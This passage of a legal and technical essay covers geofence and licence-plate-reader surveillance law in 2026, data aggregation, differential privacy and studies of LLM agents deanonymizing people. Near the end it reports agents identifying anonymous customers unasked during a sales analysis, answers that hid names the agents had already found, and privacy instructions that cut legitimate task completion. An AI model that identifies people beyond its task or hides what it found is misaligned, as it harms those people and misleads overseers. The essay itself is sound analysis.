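Kagan's principle that a search is good or bad from the start is a problem for any rule based on what combined data reveals, because the inference appears only after someone has combined the data. Suppose two officers in the example city each look up one car's movements over 30 days (Use B). One finds a commuter who drives the same road every day, and the other finds a driver who visits the kidney clinic three times a week. If only the second lookup were a search, neither officer could have known beforehand whether to ask for a warrant.

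A rule can avoid this by depending on what a method is able to reveal, which the city knows before anyone types in a plate. Thirty days of sightings from 200 cameras can expose a medical routine, whether or not a particular driver has one. Both lookups would then need the same permission, but officers would also have to seek it for many lookups that turn out to be harmless. A legislature could add limits that depend on the result, such as a ban on using or sharing an inference about someone's health, because these apply only once the inference exists.

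### The dissents and the property argument

Kagan relied on Alito's 2012 opinion in *Jones*, which had distinguished short-term from long-term monitoring. Alito, now in dissent, kept to that distinction. He wrote that *Carpenter* had left open the question of periods shorter than a week, and that two hours of location data from around a credit union could not show police all of Chatrie's movements. He added that Location History was optional and that most account holders did not use it. If police happened to learn about a visit to a private place, he argued, a court could exclude that part of the evidence and keep the rest.

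Alito conceded that duration limits raise awkward questions but argued that the majority's line does too. Card payments can show that someone has visited a psychiatrist, donated to a church or gone to a gay bar, yet *Miller* still leaves bank records unprotected. He asked whether police now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He added in a footnote that a single company may supply a customer's phone plan, maps, payments and shopping and has reasons to combine the data, and that combining it will make records harder to sort by type.

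This is the dissent's best point. If location records deserve protection because they are so revealing, combined purchase and search records that reveal as much seem to deserve it too. Kagan answers that location records are more revealing than bank slips and not truly "shared". That explains why *Miller* did not decide this case, but not how an officer should treat a file that combines several kinds of record, each unprotected on its own.

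In a single paragraph, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and the decision to hear the case, but thought that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google. Someone can therefore consistently support protecting a week of records and oppose protecting these two hours, but anyone who relies only on the length of the period has to answer the questions in footnote 9.

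Gorsuch would abandon the reasonable-expectation test. The Fourth Amendment protects "papers" and "effects", and he understood effects to mean personal property. Google's terms described the records as the user's information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete them. Virginia's computer crime statute also classes computer data as property. In Gorsuch's view, people don't give up such data by handing it to a company, just as they don't give up a car by handing the keys to a valet. Alito replied that police had received a spreadsheet of facts about where Chatrie had been, and that nobody owns historical facts. Tokson considers Gorsuch's view possible but notes that no authority settles whether such data is property.

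Gorsuch's approach does not depend on how much police look at, since police who read one page of a diary have searched it. But it offers little protection against aggregation. A driver in the example city cannot edit or delete the city's record of a plate, and so has a much weaker claim to own it. The driver's claim to own a conclusion that software draws from 180 such records is weaker still. Secure Justice's *Chatrie*, a post by a US advocacy group, welcomes the result and, like Gorsuch, criticizes the existing tests, arguing that both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine have outlived their usefulness.

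### What remains undecided

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "narrow and incremental" because it mainly removes the time limit that *Carpenter* had left open. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr calls it surprising and expansive, and says people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. The holding is narrow, since it covers phone location records, but the arguments for it would support a much broader one.

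Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but it says it can no longer answer them because in July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' own devices. Alito cited this change as a reason not to hear the case. Other companies still hold similar data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them. After *Chatrie*, police would normally need a warrant to get that information from Starbucks, except in emergencies. The justices did not address location data that the government buys.

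The Court also left the validity of the warrant to the Fourth Circuit. Chatrie argued that Google had to search every user's account in the database to find 19 phones, which he compared to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain contraband. A similar question arises when software examines every face in a month of footage to find one person. If Chatrie is right, no geofence warrant can be valid, and the same reasoning would threaten warrants for all the phones that connected to a cell tower near a murder, or for everyone who searched online for a particular poison. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has already held that all geofence warrants are unconstitutional.

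Jackson and Sotomayor focused on the later steps. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list and gave no criteria, so police decided for themselves whose wider movements to examine and whose names to obtain. Kerr defends the first step and finds the second unclear.

The Fourth Circuit has scheduled argument for 9 December 2026. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. In Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026), Kerr predicts the judges will reject the Fifth Circuit's categorical view, and says the resulting conflict may send the case back to the Supreme Court. He reports that judges in the Fifth Circuit now refuse to sign such warrants, which leaves prosecutors few ways to challenge the rule there.

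The decision is unlikely to help Chatrie. Even if the warrant was invalid, the officers relied on it when no court had told them not to, and most of the Fourth Circuit judges who considered the good-faith exception have already said it applies. Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court and then lost on the same ground.

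## How many harmless photographs make a search

After *Chatrie*, judges no longer have to count phone location records to decide whether police conducted a search. That doesn't help them with licence plate readers, because one photograph of a car on a public road is plainly not a search. A judge who thinks police need a warrant for a month of these photographs must either adopt a threshold rule, which applies only once the data passes a certain amount or duration, or treat the whole system as different in kind from a camera. Judges faced this choice in four cases in 2026 and found a search in only one.

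### What a plate reader records

A fixed reader is a camera on a roadside pole. The system stores each passing car's plate, a photograph, and features such as make and model, along with the time and place. Police can search these records by plate or description, or ask for every vehicle that passed through an area at a given time, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown explains in Reason. An area search is the road equivalent of the geofence in *Chatrie*, since officers start with a place and get a list of cars.

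A query by description can expose many other drivers. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* covers *United States v. Martin*, in which an officer looked for a robbery suspect's car using a description from a petrol station's cameras. The query returned 2,500 photographs from the previous 30 days, the most the system shows for one query, and the officer checked them by hand. The court held that three hits on the suspect's car were too few to count as a search under *Carpenter*. Most of the other photographs presumably showed cars with no link to the robbery.

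San José, California, put readers on police cars in 2006, began installing fixed ones in 2022 and had 474 by August 2026, according to the radio station KALW (2026). The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that is suing the city in federal court, reports that San José first kept the records for a year, then cut this to 30 days. More than 1,000 of its police employees can search them, as can employees of nearly 300 other public bodies in California.

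The law firm also cites audit records showing nearly 2.5 million searches of the database in half a year, or almost 14,000 a day. The city's transparency page showed only about 4,000 in 30 days. The two counts cover different periods and may not measure the same thing, but the gap suggests most searches came from outside San José.

Sharing can extend far beyond one state. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras nationwide, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital.

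### Four rulings

In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's 176 cameras, which had photographed one of them 475 times in about four and a half months. In January a federal judge ruled for the city without a trial, answering "not today" to the question of whether the network had become intrusive enough to count as a search. According to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, the judge reasoned that the cameras do not capture the whole of anyone's movements because they record cars only at fixed points on public roads and do not track drivers constantly.

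In September, Judge Virginia Phillips of the federal court for the Central District of California decided *United States v. Riley*. In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr describes it as the first such ruling he knew of after *Chatrie*. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the cameras of Culver City and Carson and obtained four photographs from each city. Phillips held that eight photographs fell far short of the "near perfect surveillance" in the phone cases. Police could infer part of the defendant's route but not recreate all of it, even with information from other sources.

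On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill of the federal court in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Kyle*. Deputy sheriff Freddie Alaniz had noticed a car with a California plate and run the plate through Flock's network. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had seen no violation and had nothing to investigate, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). The query returned more than 50 sightings from the past month, in several states.

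*US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the records showed a short trip from Oklahoma to the border of California and Arizona and back towards Missouri. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for a traffic violation, and Hill accepted that the stop was lawful. Alaniz gave her a warning, told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking, and held her to wait for a police dog after she refused a search. Officers then found methamphetamine. Hill ruled that both the query and the prolonged stop were unconstitutional, and excluded the evidence that followed.

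The next day a state judge, Jeffrey El-Hajj, dismissed a suit by two non-profit groups against San José. Menconi (2026), in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*, reports that El-Hajj followed a California appeal court, which had found that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. The groups had sued under California's constitution, not the Fourth Amendment. The judge weighed no evidence about how much the cameras reveal, because the case ended on a demurrer, which argues that a suit would fail even if all its factual allegations were true.

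| | Norfolk | Riley | Kyle | San José |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | January | September | 1 October | 2 October |
| Cameras | 176 | Those of two cities | Flock's national network | About 500 |
| Records at issue | 475 photographs of one plaintiff in about four and a half months | Eight photographs | More than 50 sightings in a month | The stored records in general |
| Main reason | Cameras do not capture the whole of a person's movements | Too few photographs to reconstruct the defendant's life or route | Indiscriminate tracking over an extended period | No expectation of privacy on public streets |
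| *Chatrie* | Not yet decided | Distinguished | Followed | Plaintiffs say the judge ignored its importance |
| Warrant needed? | No | No | Yes | No |

### What divides the judges

The number of photographs does not explain these results, because by that measure *Schmidt* would have been the easier case for finding a search. The Norfolk plaintiff's 475 sightings average about 3.5 a day, or 105 in 30 days, roughly twice as many as in Kyle's history.

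The disagreement is partly over the gaps between cameras. In Norfolk and in *Riley*, the gaps meant that police could not know everywhere a driver had been. The phone records in *Carpenter* located the suspect nearly 30 times as often as Norfolk's cameras photographed the plaintiff, and Hill conceded that plate readers reveal less than phones. But the gaps matter less if the worry is what police can infer. One well-placed camera, such as the one near the kidney clinic, can expose a medical routine even if no other camera photographs the car all month. A plate reader also gives an exact location, which the records in *Carpenter* did not.

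The judges also disagree about how much it matters that the cars were on public roads. For El-Hajj, being on public streets was enough. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama took a similar view when he refused to exclude plate records in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Sanders reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and called each record a "snapshot" of a car at one moment. Hill answered the public-roads argument by saying that phones also move through places where people can see their owners.

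That answer is incomplete, because people also carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, where cars don't go. Hill also extended *Chatrie* to public roads, which the majority had treated separately when it distinguished *Knotts*. The *Jones* concurrences support her better, because they concerned a car on public roads.

Another difference is whose cameras the police searched. Hill gave weight to the sharing of records. In an example that Brown quotes, Hill wrote that we might expect a friend to mention having seen our car last week, but not a stranger to produce a 30-day log and offer it to police across the country. Tulsa County's own cameras could never have shown Kyle near Arizona. The deputy's query revealed so much because other places had bought cameras and pooled the records. In *Riley*, by contrast, police had queried only two cities. Residents usually hear how many cameras are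 in their own force's area, but that number may be a poor guide to what its officers can find.

The three judges who ruled after *Chatrie* under the Fourth Amendment also read it differently. The *Chatrie* majority had declined to measure a search by how little police took from a vast database. Phillips, looking at eight photographs, came close to using that measure. But she also found that the evidence did not show that police could reconstruct the defendant's movements in any area "with no real effort", so she might rule differently if a defendant proved that they could. Hill focused on the system's reach and on officers' freedom to consult it "for any purpose whenever convenient". Lewis declined to "speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities", although assessing what the network can already do does not require speculation.

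The purpose of the query may have influenced the outcomes too. Alaniz had no suspicion when he ran Kyle's plate, while the police in *Riley* were investigating two kidnappings. In law, the reason for a query affects whether a search is reasonable, not whether it is a search. But Virginia's requirement of reasonable suspicion would separate the two cases as the judges did, without requiring a count of photographs.

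### What police can know before they search

A police department needs to know whether an officer must get a warrant before typing in a plate. El-Hajj's reasoning gives the clearest answer, that no query needs one. The drawback is that the same reasoning would apply if the city put a camera at every junction, or used what Hill imagined as "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". The city's lawyers argued that the network functions like standard surveillance cameras, according to KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*. Each camera does, but an officer watching an ordinary camera cannot type in a plate and see a month of journeys.

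The Norfolk ruling is clear for now, but "not today" leaves open that the answer may be yes one day. The city doesn't know how many cameras would change the answer, and it might find out only when a judge excludes evidence from a case.

If whether a query is a search depends on how many photographs it returns, as parts of *Riley* suggest, an officer cannot know beforehand whether it is one. A department could remove much of the uncertainty by configuring its software to show officers without a warrant only the few hours around a crime, or only a car's latest sightings. It would then have to stop officers from running many small queries, so its software settings would have to address Kerr's grouping problem.

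Hill's approach depends on the length of the history requested, which officers do know. But she required a warrant only for some queries, and a deputy cannot tell from her phrase "an extended period" whether three days is too long. Her ruling also does not bind other judges. Constantin notes that three other federal courts in Oklahoma had held that such queries are not searches, and that the regional appeals court has not decided the question. A cautious sheriff there could require a warrant for any history longer than a day. That would slow officers down but would not stop them from finding a car that had just left the scene of a robbery.

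A court could instead classify the technology as a whole, as Gray and Citron proposed. *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, similarly argues that the programme is a search because of its "sprawling surveillance capabilities". Officers would then know that every query needs some justification, even one for a single photograph of a getaway car.

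### One more camera

Suppose a judge has held that the example city's network of 200 cameras is lawful but that a much denser one would not be. The city then adds one camera. Could that make the network unlawful?

To estimate what the camera would add, suppose the city has 1,000 junctions and puts cameras at 200 of them, chosen at random. A resident who makes two trips a day and passes 15 junctions on each would pass six cameras a day on average, which gives the 180 sightings in 30 days of the original example. The chance of passing no camera on a given trip is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 3.5%.

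| Cameras | Trips with at least one photograph | Photographs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.7% | 45 |
| 100 | 79.4% | 90 |
| 200 | 96.5% | 180 |
| 201 | 96.5% | 181 |
| 400 | Over 99.9% | 360 |

The extra camera adds about one photograph a month, and the figures rise smoothly, so there is no natural place for a judge to draw a line. The rulings don't follow the order of these figures either. Kyle's history resembles that of a driver in the 50-camera city, and the Norfolk plaintiff's is closer to that of a driver in the 100-camera city. Real cities put cameras on busy roads, so they would need fewer cameras than the model suggests to photograph most drivers.

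If the answer depends on the size of the network and changes somewhere between 200 cameras and 1,000, then some additional camera must change it, even though nobody could say which. Courts already apply many standards with blurred edges, such as careless driving, and they decide particular cases without locating the exact boundary, as Alito did in *Jones*. But a motorist can keep well clear of careless driving by slowing down, while a police department has to guess how few cameras would keep it well clear of a search.

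The number of cameras is also a poor measure of what a network reveals. A 201st camera outside the kidney clinic could reveal more about drivers than 50 cameras on the ring road, which people use for many reasons. The privacy group EPIC (2026) adds in the Norfolk appeal that police can combine plate data with other data to infer who people are.

The extra camera could also belong to another agency. If a neighbouring county bought 500 cameras and shared its records, a query that had been lawful for the city might start to need a warrant, although the city had bought nothing. A city that joins a national network gains access to thousands of cameras by changing a setting. Under a rule based on network size, a department would need to know how many cameras every other member had installed to know whether its own queries required a warrant.

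A better rule would limit what an officer may retrieve without a warrant, for example to 48 hours of one car's movements. Additional cameras would then make the permitted result more detailed, but they would not change the legality of the network. The number would be arbitrary, so legislators should set it, since, as Kerr accepts, they are free to draw arbitrary lines.

### The appeals

Three federal appeals courts have cases that could settle part of this question. The Norfolk plaintiffs filed their *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Institute for Justice, 2026) in the Fourth Circuit in April, and the appeal was still pending in October. The Baltimore planes case is a useful precedent for them, because the full Fourth Circuit took account of the other data that police held. The city can answer that the planes followed each dot for hours, while Norfolk's cameras record a car only as it passes.

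The Eleventh Circuit heard argument in July in *United States v. Slaybaugh*, an appeal from an earlier ruling by Lewis. Georgia and 15 other states asked the court to uphold that ruling (State of Georgia, 2026), but it had not decided the case by mid-September. In the Sixth Circuit, *United States v. Sturdivant* concerns a man charged with several robberies. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question" in the opinion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief in the Sixth Circuit on 9 November asking for a warrant requirement (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

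The plaintiffs' lawyers in the San José case intend to appeal. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, argue that the judge ignored the importance of Supreme Court decisions on aggregated data. Because the case rests on California's constitution, it could continue even if the Supreme Court ruled that plate queries are not Fourth Amendment searches.

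Commentators disagree about the trend. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads recent federal and state cases as signs that the cameras are unconstitutional. Flock's spokesman told reporters that Hill's ruling defied "the overwhelming weight of authority" and would probably fall on appeal. Hill's decision is one of very few against such queries, and Lewis has already rejected it. Most rulings so far favour Flock, but most of those came before *Chatrie*, and Kerr sees good reason to expect that decision to make courts reconsider plate readers.

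Officials in some places have acted without waiting for the courts. San José's council voted in March to restrict use of the system, and KALW counted nine Californian cities that had cancelled Flock contracts by early August. Later that month, Florida's transportation officials ordered local police to remove plate readers from land along state highways within 30 days, citing privacy, misuse and the technology's rapid spread, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026).

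## When combined analyses become a new capability

Each added camera gives the example city about one more photograph of each driver a month, but the city's ability to draw conclusions from its photographs may not grow as evenly. Its clues may fit several people until one more clue rules out all but one, so a small addition can give the city an answer it did not have before.

### Five clues in a city of a million

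Suppose an investigator wants to name the author of an anonymous letter in a city of one million people. The letter reveals five facts about its writer, such as trade, district and hobby. Each fact fits one resident in 20. The facts are independent, so fitting one makes a person no more likely to fit another.

| Clues used | Strangers who still fit | Chance that a random pick from those who fit is the author |
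|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 86% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 99% |

Each clue divides the number of matching strangers by 20. That amounts to 4.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking out one person in a million takes about 20 bits. Four clues supply 17 bits and five supply nearly 22, so the investigator can identify the person only with the fifth clue.

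The clues identify the author in any order. If the investigator had started with the hobby and ended with the trade, the trade would have revealed the name. A court that examines an investigation one act at a time, or anyone else who asks which step identified the author, will pick whichever clue came last.

Real clues often overlap. Suppose one clue is the writer's district, another is the school their children attend, and half the people in the district use that school. Once the investigator knows the district, learning the school halves the number of strangers who fit instead of dividing it by 20, and the five clues leave about three strangers. Sightings of a car overlap even more. If a driver parks near the kidney clinic every Monday and Wednesday, seeing the car there on Friday adds little, and the 180 sightings of a commuter amount to far fewer than 180 independent clues.

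Clues can also be wrong. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of error and the investigator requires all five to fit. All five are right only 59% of the time. The rest of the time, the search rules out the author, and it sometimes returns a stranger who fits by chance. When it returns exactly one name, that name belongs to a stranger about 18% of the time, and the investigator can't tell from the result when this has happened. Allowing one mismatch would keep the author in the search more often, but about 30 strangers would then fit. The investigator would need seven clues, with one mismatch allowed, to reduce the number of strangers to about 0.1 on average.

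A few location records can single out most people in a dataset, but further records add less when they overlap with what is already known. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in Shenzhen, China, found that four points singled out nearly 75%, and that further points raised the share only to about 80%. Overlap probably explains much of this ceiling, since anyone who knows four of a person's usual places can often guess the fifth. Larger datasets offer less protection than one might hope, according to a later paper from de Montjoye's group, *The risk of re-identification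 remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, which estimated the effect with a statistical model of people's movements.

Four data points may single out one phone among a million, but to identify its owner, somebody still has to connect that phone with a person, for example through an address or a public post.

### Adding up what each analysis reveals

Computer scientists have an exact account of how small disclosures accumulate. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, is a standard for publishing statistics about people. The publisher adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any individual.

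The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. An analysis M meets the standard at level epsilon (ε) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Epsilon limits how much one analysis can reveal about any one person. At an epsilon of 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's record can make any given answer at most 10.5% more likely.

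Suppose the city publishes noisy counts of regular visitors to the kidney clinic. A neighbour already knows every record except one, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the missing record belongs to a dialysis patient. One count at an epsilon of 0.1 can raise that estimate to at most 1.1%.

If the city publishes 100 such counts, with fresh noise each time, the probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities, so the limits multiply too: (e^0.1)^100 = e^10, or about 22,000. The exponents add, so 100 analyses at an epsilon of 0.1 together allow an epsilon of up to 10. The neighbour's 1% could then rise to as much as 99.6%, although no single count could have moved it noticeably. In the anonymous letter example, a factor of 22,000 falls between the effect of three clues, which multiply to 8,000, and four, which multiply to 160,000.

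This is a ceiling, and the actual leak may be much smaller. A refined version of the theorem gives about 6.3 instead of 10 if the publisher accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. Under either calculation, the total rises with each new analysis, no matter who runs it. Ten agencies that each allow an epsilon of 1 on the same records also reach a combined 10, even if none knows about the others.

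Differential privacy cannot make Use B safe. An officer who looks up one car wants to know exactly where it went, but a differentially private answer must be almost equally likely whatever that car did. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns. If the counts show that most people who park near the clinic three times a week are patients, an observer who knows that a driver parks there that often can infer that the driver is probably a patient, even if the driver's record was never in the database.

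Lermen and colleagues argue that frameworks of this kind were designed for structured databases and do not account for AI systems that read ordinary text. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker does with the published answers, so their point is better put as a limit on what it covers. It does not cover forum posts, which people publish word for word, with no noise and no running total.

### Experiments with language models

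Older work on identifying people from scattered data needed neat tables and a specialist to write the matching software. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can work from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues showed that these models could guess traits like location, occupation and income from people's online comments. The post about the hook turn, which GPT-4 placed in Melbourne, also complained about the price of "34d" and recalled watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) that the bra size and the television series suggest a woman aged 45 to 50. These traits don't name the writer, but each one would work as a clue in the calculation above.

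Researchers have since tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search and choose their own next step. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional clue helps an agent identify someone. They used film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a competition. For each test they took 1,000 anonymous customers and copied a few of one customer's ratings, then changed half of the copied scores by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to find that customer among the 1,000. The table compares its success rate with that of a conventional matching program.

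| Ratings known | Conventional program | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |
| 4 | 90–92% | 95% | 97% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 8 | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |

With six or eight ratings, AI added almost nothing to the success rate. GPT-5 had a clear advantage with only two ratings, where it made better use of weak hints such as how close the dates were. Claude 4.5 often could not choose between several plausible customers with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. The more general difference is that experts had to build the conventional program, while the agents worked from instructions in plain English.

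Lermen and colleagues tried the harder task of naming people on the open web. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, and removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. Their agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It cost between $1 and $4 per person, for work that the researchers estimate could take a human investigator hours. The 67% success rate would be lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous, because they are harder to find than people who link their accounts in public.

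The same paper tests the effect of more clues and more candidates. When the researchers matched Reddit users across film forums, allowing one wrong match in ten, they identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a separate test that matched professional profiles to forum accounts, they raised the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000, and the success rate fell only from 68% to 55%. We would expect a gradual decline from the arithmetic of the anonymous letter, because an investigator needs only one and a half more clues when there are 89 times as many candidates.

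In the most recent test, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people behind 1,250 real interviews about how people use AI at work, with names removed. They could confirm a match for only 43 of them (3.4%), and they could not tell how many they had missed because nobody outside the interview project knew the true identities. They therefore wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages, and the five best systems named 47% to 48% of those people. The rate was lower for the real interviews partly because the true identities were unavailable, but also because identification depends heavily on whether a person has left material on the web for a search to find.

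Removing names gave little protection. The researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects the systems had already identified, and at least one system still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. Some open models named 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

### Four meanings of "new"

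These experiments support the claim that combined analysis can amount to a new capability. But the term "new capability" has at least four meanings, and the example city's three uses do not all qualify under each one.

In one sense, combined analyses become a new capability when they give an answer that none of them contains alone. Suppose a clinic's list gives card numbers and diagnoses, and a gym's list gives the same card numbers and names. Neither list alone shows who is ill, because the clinic's has no names and the gym's has no diagnoses, but together they do. This is a counterexample to Judge Sentelle's argument about adding zeros, because each list by itself reveals nothing about a named person's health. The anonymous letter is different, because each clue gives some information about who wrote it, and the clues identify the writer only when they add up to enough information.

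Ko and colleagues built this property into a second experiment. Each test had two tables of ten people, one without names, and exactly one person appeared in both. They discarded any test that an agent could solve from one table alone. Chen and colleagues use a similar definition for the deepest layer of their scheme, which covers patterns that exist in no single source. The 60 people they surveyed rated these patterns as more invasive than traits inferred from a single text, but disagreed sharply about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all.

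This definition does not identify a new capability because, as Kerr points out, detectives have always reached conclusions that no single observation contained. It describes a kind of result but leaves out how easily anyone can get it.

In a second sense, a capability is new when its cost collapses. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) tried to put figures on the concurring opinions in *Jones*, where Justice Alito had relied on the expense of long surveillance without estimating it. They start from an FBI agent's pay and benefits of about $131,000 for 2,600 working hours a year, or $50 an hour. Following someone covertly on foot takes about five agents, which costs $250 an hour. Covert pursuit by car costs $275 by their estimate, according to The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014). They propose a rule of thumb that a new tracking technique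 violates expectations of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the previous one.

At $275 an hour, following a car around the clock for 28 days would cost $184,800. If an officer on $50 an hour needs five minutes to look up a plate, Use B costs about $4. The comparison is rough because the cameras record the car only six times a day, while a tail watches it continuously, and Bankston and Soltani's method leaves out fixed costs such as buying the cameras. But the lookup is more than 40,000 times cheaper, so it would easily pass their test even with a generous allowance for those differences. Naming a forum user for $4 would also pass if the same job took an investigator two hours.

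A cost test has a great practical advantage because police can estimate the cost before anyone runs a search. But the result depends on which technique counts as the previous one. If the price of tracking fell from $275 an hour to $55 and then to $11, neither step would be a tenfold drop, although the total would be 25-fold. This is Kerr's grouping problem with dollars instead of days. Cost also takes no account of what the police learn. The stolen-car alert in Use A is vastly cheaper than posting officers with notebooks at 200 junctions, but few people object to the alert.

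#### Reaching everyone at once

When analysis takes little effort, an operator can search for everyone who fits a pattern instead of starting with a particular person. With Use B, an officer asks what one driver has been doing. With Use C, the city can ask which drivers have a dialysis routine or have stopped going to church, and receive a list of people nobody had thought to look at.

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) distinguish cases in which "scale is more" from cases in which "scale is different". Scale is more when more of an activity causes more of the same harm. If face recognition misidentifies people, doubling its use roughly doubles the number of wrongful refusals and arrests. Scale is different when a new kind of effect appears beyond some level. Their model case is herd immunity, in which a disease stops spreading once enough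 people are vaccinated. A country with 80% of the necessary vaccinations does not have 80% of herd immunity. Similarly, face recognition at every door would prevent anyone from going anywhere in public unrecognised, which no single camera can do.

McKenna and Hartzog also point out that scale can change who is affected. A family member who takes a DNA test exposes relatives who never took one. In the example city, software could learn from thousands of patients what a dialysis routine looks like, then recognise one from three or four sightings of a new driver. Most of the evidence would come from other people, none of whom could have prevented the inference by guarding their own privacy alone. McKenna and Hartzog therefore doubt remedies that depend on individuals, such as a right to have one's own data deleted, and they criticise laws that simply multiply a fixed penalty by the number of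 victims.

They do not specify the scale at which combined analyses become a new capability. Epidemiologists can calculate a threshold for herd immunity, but nobody has calculated one for the loss of anonymity in public. The clue arithmetic does give a threshold for the narrower matter of naming someone, which is reached when fewer than one stranger is expected to fit all the clues. The number of clues needed depends on the size of the population, and in a town of 20,000 it is four instead of five.

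Reach also depends on price. If every car in the example city passed the cameras as often as the resident's does, the 30 million stored sightings would belong to about 167,000 drivers. One officer spending five minutes on each driver would need more than five years. At Lermen and colleagues' price of $1 to $4 a person, an AI agent could investigate them all once for $167,000 to $667,000, but doing so every night would cost at least $61 million a year. Ordinary database software can count every car's visits to the clinic at almost no cost. At early 2026 prices, then, a city could afford to run simple pattern searches on everyone and detailed AI investigations on a few thousand people, probably those the simple searches had flagged.

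#### Combining without being asked

The remaining meaning is that a system acts without a human. In Ko and colleagues' test with two tables, some agents received an innocent request, such as finding out whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more. Nobody asked them to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 still matched anonymous reviewers to customers in 77% of these cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the request was to find any customer who appeared in both tables, the figures rose to 92%, 48% and 85%.

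Rules that depend on purpose have trouble with this. Virginia's statute requires an officer to record the reason for each query, and in these cases the true reason would have been sales analysis. The person responsible for the query did not choose to identify anyone and might not have noticed that the software had done so.

Instructions to respect privacy reduce identification but can also interfere with legitimate work. In the same experiment, they cut unrequested identification to 7% or less. But when the request was to track down a named customer, Claude 4.5's score for completing the legitimate part of the work fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Wen and Li found that such instructions reduced correct naming from 75.1% to 21.6%. Of the answers that withheld the name, 37% came from runs in which the agent had already found it, so an inspector who read only the answers would have missed those identifications.

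None of these agents acted on a name once they had it, such as by refusing a loan or sending a patrol car, so the experiments are evidence about unattended inference, not unattended decisions. Automation alone is also a poor sign of a new capability. Use A sends its alerts automatically, but it infers nothing that needs more than one sighting.

| Meaning of "new" | Use A: alert for a wanted car | Use B: one car's past month | Use C: nightly profile of every driver |
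|---|---|---|---|
| An answer no part contains | No | Usually | Yes |
| A collapse in cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
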